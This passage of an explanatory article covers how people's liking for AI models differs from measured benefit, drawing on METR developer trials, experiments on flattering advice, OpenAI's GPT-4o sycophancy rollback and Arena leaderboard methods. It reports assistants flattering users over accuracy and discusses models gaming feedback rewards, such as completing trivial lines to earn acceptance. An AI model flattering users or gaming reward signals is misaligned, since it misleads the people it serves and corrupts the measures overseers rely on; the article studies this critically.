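That is a drop of 31%. If the published ranges are 95% intervals with independent errors, the true drop is probably between 5% and 50%. Part of the drop could reflect who returned, because the ten who did may have been the developers AI already suited best.

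METR considers the new data unreliable because developers' preference for using AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even on half their tasks. One developer from the original trial was torn about returning, explaining, "I really like using AI!" Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer left unfinished every task that had to be done without it.

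Withholding tasks can hide a real saving. Suppose every task takes two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but doesn't affect the rest. The average falls from 2 hours to 1.5, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit:

average time with AI = (1 × 1 hour + 2 × 2 hours) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.67 hours

The measured saving falls to 17%. METR believes that its estimates are too low for this reason and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some people from taking part. The 19% slowdown therefore describes the tools of early 2025, not current ones, and METR has not replaced it with an equally careful measurement.

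The refusals reveal a strong preference for AI, since developers gave up paid work. They don't show whether the developers wanted AI because it saved time, because they believed it did, or because it saved effort.

METR has tried easier ways to measure the benefit. In an analysis of work by seven of its own staff, METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings were about 1.5 to 13 times, which the author regards as a soft upper limit. A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast, but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, someone might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but they would never have spent a week on it. METR warns that these answers may be too high, given how much the developers in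 the original trial overestimated their time savings.

### Flattering advice

People using coding tools want to finish sooner, which is also what the researchers measure. But someone who asks for advice about an argument may want to hear that they were right. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

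In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged their side to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the approving AI, on scales from 1 to 7:

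| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People liked the flattering AI better and were more inclined to return to it, but they became less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants thought more highly of the advice when told it came from a human, but it still influenced them when they knew it came from an AI. Many described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair".

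How bad these effects are depends on who was at fault. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due. In the real disputes, nobody checked who was to blame, and a person who had done nothing wrong might be better off not apologising. The results also don't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because the other AI openly disapproved of the participant, and people may have disliked the criticism more than they enjoyed the praise. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral AI because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

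In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could do some harm.

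People who talked to the flattering AI felt more understood than those who talked to the neutral one, and this difference grew over the three weeks. They also found the AI more helpful and felt better after talking to it. But by the end, the flattering group was slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random person from the flattering group would be more satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were equally satisfied.

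That effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference from the neutral group in emotional well-being, time spent with other people, or willingness to admit they might be wrong. The trial gives some evidence that flattery harms people socially, but much better evidence that people like it without gaining anything the researchers could detect outside the conversation.

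In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs and chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the flattering AI, well above the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

People's liking for flattery also seems to have a limit. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies to personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell when the flattery became obvious. Perceived warmth also stopped rising. Training on such ratings might therefore produce an assistant that agrees subtly, which is harder for users to notice than open flattery.

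### The case for what people like

Satisfaction has value even when it doesn't raise another measure. Feeling understood is good in itself, and so is an easier day at work. A developer who spends 119 minutes on a task that would otherwise take 100, but is less tired afterwards, may have made a sensible trade. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and nobody had to pay, but it suggests that people value these tools a great deal.

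A system also has to be pleasant enough for people to use it. The help someone gets depends on both how often they use a system and how much it helps each time:

total gain = share of occasions on which they use it × average gain per use

Suppose a demanding advisor raises accuracy by 20 points when people consult it, but they do so on only 30% of claims. A pleasant advisor raises accuracy by 10 points, and people consult it on 80% of claims. Averaged over all claims, the gains are 6 and 8 points, so the pleasant advisor helps people more. The trial of rhetorical styles could miss this effect because participants met each advisor for only five claims and could not permanently stop using one.

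The same formula counts against a harmful system. If talking to a flattering AI makes someone less willing to repair a friendship, their wish to return to the AI increases the damage. The argument from autonomy also depends on people knowing what they are choosing. METR's original participants didn't knowingly trade speed for ease, because they believed they had both. The people who chose the flattering AI didn't know that the researchers had told it to agree with them.

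The systems users like more can also help them more. This was true of the favourite partner in the burrito game and of CollabLLM, whose users were more satisfied and finished sooner. In both cases, people could notice the help as it happened.

### Later endorsement

The trials cover the three quantities unevenly:

| Trial | Momentary satisfaction | Later endorsement | Measured benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
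| Sabouri and colleagues: eight styles of advice | Ratings of each advisor | Partly: a ranking made after feedback | Correct answers |
| Becker and colleagues: software developers | Only comments about effort | No: developers judged their savings without seeing the results | Time per task |
| Cheng and colleagues: disputes | Ratings of quality and trust, and wish to return | No | Mostly stated intentions to make amends |
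| Ibrahim and colleagues: three weeks of advice | Ratings after each conversation | No | Self-reported social satisfaction and well-being |

The last two entries in the final column are weaker measures than a count of correct answers. People who intend to apologise may not do so, and satisfaction with one's social life is subjective. Both are still useful because participants were not rating the AI when they answered those questions.

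Researchers could test later endorsement fairly easily with developers by showing them how long their own tasks took with and without AI, then asking whether they wanted to keep using it. Developers who said yes despite a slowdown could credibly say they prefer ease to speed, and training on their preference would respect an informed choice.

Advice about disputes is harder to test, because flattery can change the judgement people later use to evaluate the advice. Someone who becomes convinced that they were right in a quarrel with a friend may endorse the advice a month later for that reason, even if the friendship has ended. Researchers would have to follow what happened to the relationship and ask the other person too.

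## What deployed assistants show

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with an updated version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, far more than any trial could recruit. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' ratings, and withdrew it within days because its replies were too flattering. The company describes what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

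### The GPT-4o update

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines rewards for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's guidelines, and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

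OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change can reverse the result. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The combined reward is

reward = w × main signal + (1 − w) × user feedback

If w is 75%, the candid reply wins by 0.725 to 0.675. If w is 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training can then turn that small advantage into a strong habit, as it did with the 60% majority in the earlier reward model example.

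OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting signs. Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

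The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

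The A/B test may have correctly shown that users preferred the update. Comparing similar groups of users can show that a new version causes more thumbs-ups, but a thumbs-up doesn't show that the advice was good. The controlled trials of flattery found the same gap between liking an assistant and benefiting from it.

Once everyone had the update, there was no longer a comparison group. Observation can still show that a behaviour exists, because anyone can read a reply that praises a reckless plan, but it is much worse at establishing causes. OpenAI reversed all the changes at once, so the rollback doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed, and the company says only that the signal "likely" amplified the problem. To measure its contribution, OpenAI would have to train versions that each leave out one change. Measuring the harm to users would also require a comparison with similar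 people who had kept the old version.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether the problem returned

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes give experts a chance to block a model that users like, which they did not have in April.

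OpenAI continued to use user feedback. In its first statement, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to offer several default personalities, since one default can't suit everyone. Measuring long-term satisfaction should reveal advice that people come to regret, but it may not reveal flattery. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering AI.

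Later evidence on sycophancy is indirect. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven AI assistants in late 2025. Only 5 of 170 answers about frustrations mentioned sycophancy, all about Claude. This low number isn't very reassuring, because many people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described a flattering AI as objective. In 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reported that AI agents sometimes push back against users but rarely hold their ground. Giving in under pressure is a form of sycophancy, so at least that form had not disappeared. Neither finding shows whether ChatGPT's behaviour of April 2025 came back.

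### How votes become ratings

Arena's best-known ranking is based entirely on human preference. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena before it took its present name. In June 2026 it reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

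A model's share of wins would be a misleading score, because some models face harder opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model and converts the results to a scale like the one for chess ratings, where

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against opponents rated 1000, while model B wins 50% against opponents rated 1200. A has the higher share of wins, but the formula gives A a rating of about 1070 and B a rating of 1200. In a direct comparison, B should win about 68% of the time.

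These votes are mostly stated preferences, since voting for a model doesn't commit anyone to using it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that comes slightly closer to revealed preference. Its users compare two answers in the middle of an ordinary conversation, and the interface then nudges them to continue with the winner.

An answer's position and the conversation before it can also affect votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, perhaps because those answers seemed to continue the conversation more naturally. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the ratings.

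### Length, style and accuracy

Voters may also favour an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. To separate this from the rest of a model's appeal, Arena adds the style of the answers to the formula:

ln(chance A wins ÷ chance B wins) = strength of A − strength of B + c × (style of A − style of B)

The calculation finds the value of c that best fits the votes. Arena first measured style by length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings. If differences in length and headings are measured in standard deviations, as is usual in this kind of analysis, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 56% of the time. When the ranking accounted for style and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental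 version of Llama 4 dropped, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

This adjustment can remove too much. A longer answer might win because it contains a useful warning the shorter one omits, and the formula would count some of that benefit as style. Arena acknowledges that positive answers may also be better in ways its analysis doesn't measure. A cleaner test would show voters the same content at different lengths or in different tones.

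In July 2026 Arena began checking accuracy directly. An automated system extracted more than 2 million factual claims from models' answers and searched the web to estimate how likely each was to be true. Models that did better on accuracy tended to get more votes, but the relationship was weak. Users can now choose a ranking that combines the two by minimising

loss = (1 − w) × misfit to votes + w × misfit to accuracy results

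with w set to 25% unless the user changes it. Most of the models that voters rated highest lose points as w increases. This doesn't necessarily mean that pleasing voters makes models less accurate. When two measures are only weakly related, whatever comes top on one will usually be closer to average on the other.

In ordinary chats, 87% of claims were true, and answers averaged five claims. If errors were independent, the chance that all five claims in an answer are true would be

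0.87⁵ ≈ 50%

For ten claims, it would be about 25%. A longer answer may look more thorough to a voter even though it is more likely to contain a mistake. Arena's accuracy measure doesn't fully correct for this because it averages accuracy across claims, so an answer with one false claim out of ten scores better than an answer with one out of five.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Companies that care about a ranking have a reason to please its voters. Arena said that in April 2025 Meta had submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model without making it clear that the company had customised it to suit human preferences (statement reproduced by the programmer and AI blogger Willison, 2025). Arena said this was not what it expected from developers and added the public version to its site.

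Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They examined 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best. Meta had tested 27 in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience with it prompted the investigation.

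How much private testing helps depends on whether the versions really differ. If they are identical, the best score is simply the luckiest. For a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error is

(400 ÷ ln 10) ÷ √(3,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 points

The highest of 50 such scores should be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the true value. In its reply, Arena gives a similar figure of about 11 points, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equally good one from 50% to only 51.6%. The advantage also fades as new votes arrive. With 1,000 votes per model, luck would add about 25 points.

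Singh and colleagues' simulation showed a much larger gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note criticising the simulation, describes the claimed gain as 100 points after 20 private tests. The best of 20 random scores is usually about 1.87 standard deviations above average, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of around 54 points. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and luck alone would not produce a spread that large.

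But companies don't normally test identical copies. If 27 versions differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points above average. New votes won't erase that advantage, because voters really prefer that version. Arena considers this a benefit because testing helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues fear that companies will instead find the model that best suits Arena's voters. Both can happen, and no one can tell from votes alone which has happened.

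Arena's first response stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison thought this missed the most interesting point, which was that the policy still encourages companies to test dozens of models and hide the weaker results, from which the public could have learned something about how well those companies build models.

The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues estimated that 61.4% of the data from votes went to companies that keep their models closed, including about 20% each for OpenAI and Google. Arena replied that open models account for 40.9% of votes, not 8.8%. The paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those that publish only their weights, or 38.6% in total. The two sides therefore nearly agree on the numbers and mostly disagree about which models to count as open.

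Arena also denied favouring large companies, pointing out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because Singh and colleagues had launched private versions as part of their investigation. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, but it also promised to state explicitly that companies may test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy was unclear about this.

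Data from Arena could also help companies train models to win there. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps with Arena-style questions, but it doesn't measure how many human votes a company would gain.

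### Arena's current rules

The paper made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

| Recommendation | Current rule |
| --- | --- |
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Companies receive private results and can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several versions allowed, as far as Arena's system can handle them |
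| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No such requirement |
| Choose models for comparison fairly | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with exceptions for accuracy and user experience |
| List every retired model | A public list of models retired from comparisons |

Arena has therefore adopted the last recommendation and part of the fourth, but not the proposed ban on hiding scores. When a company has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena instead limits the effect of luck by marking the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, which addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

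Models that appear more often still generate more data. Arena reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the ratings, but the other companies still get fewer conversations to learn from. Arena also shares conversation data from private tests with the companies involved, to help them improve their models. Visitors may therefore be helping to train future models without realizing it.

### Signals from ordinary use

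Most people who use an assistant never compare two answers side by side, so developers look for signs of satisfaction in what users do anyway. Each of these signals covers a different group of people and has other possible causes:

| Signal | Who provides it | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs up or down | People who bother to click | Flattery, relief, or annoyance at something outside the reply |
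| Accepted suggestion | People who were offered one | A plan to fix it later, or a suggestion too trivial to reject |
| Edited suggestion | People who thought it worth keeping | A change of mind, or personal taste |
| Repeated request | People willing to try again | An unclear first request, or curiosity about another answer |
| Return visit | People who haven't left | Habit, price, an employer's choice, or a problem that remains unsolved |

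Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be misleading because only some users give them. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 2% of them click thumbs-up and 6% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the developer gets 14 positive ratings and 18 negative ones, or 44% approval. Now suppose a friendlier tone makes satisfied users twice as likely to click, without satisfying anyone new. Approval rises to 28 out of 46, or 61%. An A/B test would correctly attribute this increase to the new tone, but the increase comes entirely from satisfied users clicking more often.

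Accepted suggestions cover more people, since anyone who sees a suggestion has to do something with it. Imagine that a coding assistant earns 1 point for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.5 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion is worthwhile when

p − 0.5 × (1 − p) > 0, so p > 1/3

This reward teaches the assistant not to interrupt with poor guesses. But the assistant could also earn it by completing obvious lines the developer would have typed in a second. Acceptance is also a poor measure of the time someone later spends checking and repairing the code. A better signal might be how much of a suggestion remains in the project a week later, although code can also survive because nobody has looked at it.

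Repeated requests are an ambiguous signal because people stop asking both when they are satisfied and when they have given up. Return visits are also ambiguous, since many of the developers in METR's first trial kept using their AI editor even though it had slowed them down.

Arena tries to separate the effect of the model from differences between users by randomly assigning a model to each session on Agent Arena, its ranking for tasks such as writing code and creating documents. It compares each model's results with the average across models. The signals include clicks on approval buttons, praise and complaints in users' messages, and how the model responds to corrections. With enough sessions, random assignment keeps a model from looking better just because it attracted more patient users or easier tasks. But it can't make the signals valid, and the model may still affect which users click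 the approval buttons.

In September 2026, Arena fixed its measure of how well models respond to corrections. The original version counted only what happened after a user objected. Suppose one model needs correcting on 20 turns out of 100 and fixes 16, while another needs correcting on 2 and fixes 1. The first would have scored 80% and the second 50%, although the second made far fewer mistakes. The new version counts every turn that Arena can judge, so being right the first time raises a model's score. Training on the old score could have rewarded a model for making mistakes that were easy to fix.

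### A survey of current users

A survey can ask about things that clicks leave out, such as why someone chose an assistant. Awan and colleagues received 388 responses, mostly through Reddit forums about technology and through professional networks. Only 180 people completed every section. The comparisons between assistants come from a second wave of 237 people, who rated each assistant they had used from 1 to 5:

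| Assistant | Average satisfaction | People rating it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 3.80 | 45 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 139 |
| DeepSeek | 3.78 | 40 |
| Gemini | 3.51 | 88 |
| Grok | 3.50 | 26 |
| Mistral | 3.32 | 19 |
| Llama | 2.95 | 21 |

The researchers conclude that the top three satisfy users about equally despite differences in funding and benchmark scores. The survey is too small to establish this. Treating the ratings as independent, the 95% margin on the difference between Claude and ChatGPT is

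1.96 × √(1.01² ÷ 45 + 1.10² ÷ 139) ≈ 0.35 points

The true gap could therefore be larger than the observed gap between ChatGPT and Gemini. No two assistants differed significantly after the researchers corrected for 21 comparisons.

The respondents were also unusual. Among those who gave full background details, 79.5% used AI daily and 28.1% were software developers. All respondents had chosen to take part, and people with strong opinions about AI are probably more likely to do that. Those who completed the survey used AI more than those who stopped partway. A larger sample from the same forums would make the averages more precise but wouldn't make the group more representative.

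Another problem is that people who dislike an assistant tend to stop using it. Imagine that 100 people try one, and half would rate it 5 and half 2, for an average of 3.5. If 30 of the unhappy users leave, the average among those who remain is

(50 × 5 + 20 × 2) ÷ 70 ≈ 4.1

The assistant now looks better without having improved. Awan and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that newer services may instead benefit from novelty, so equal averages could mean different things.

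People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. This was the largest difference the researchers found, but both kinds of selection make it hard to explain. The researchers suggest that people judge later assistants by the first one they used. But people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it, while people who started elsewhere may keep it only for occasional jobs. Surveying new users from their first day, and continuing to survey those who leave, would help separate these explanations.
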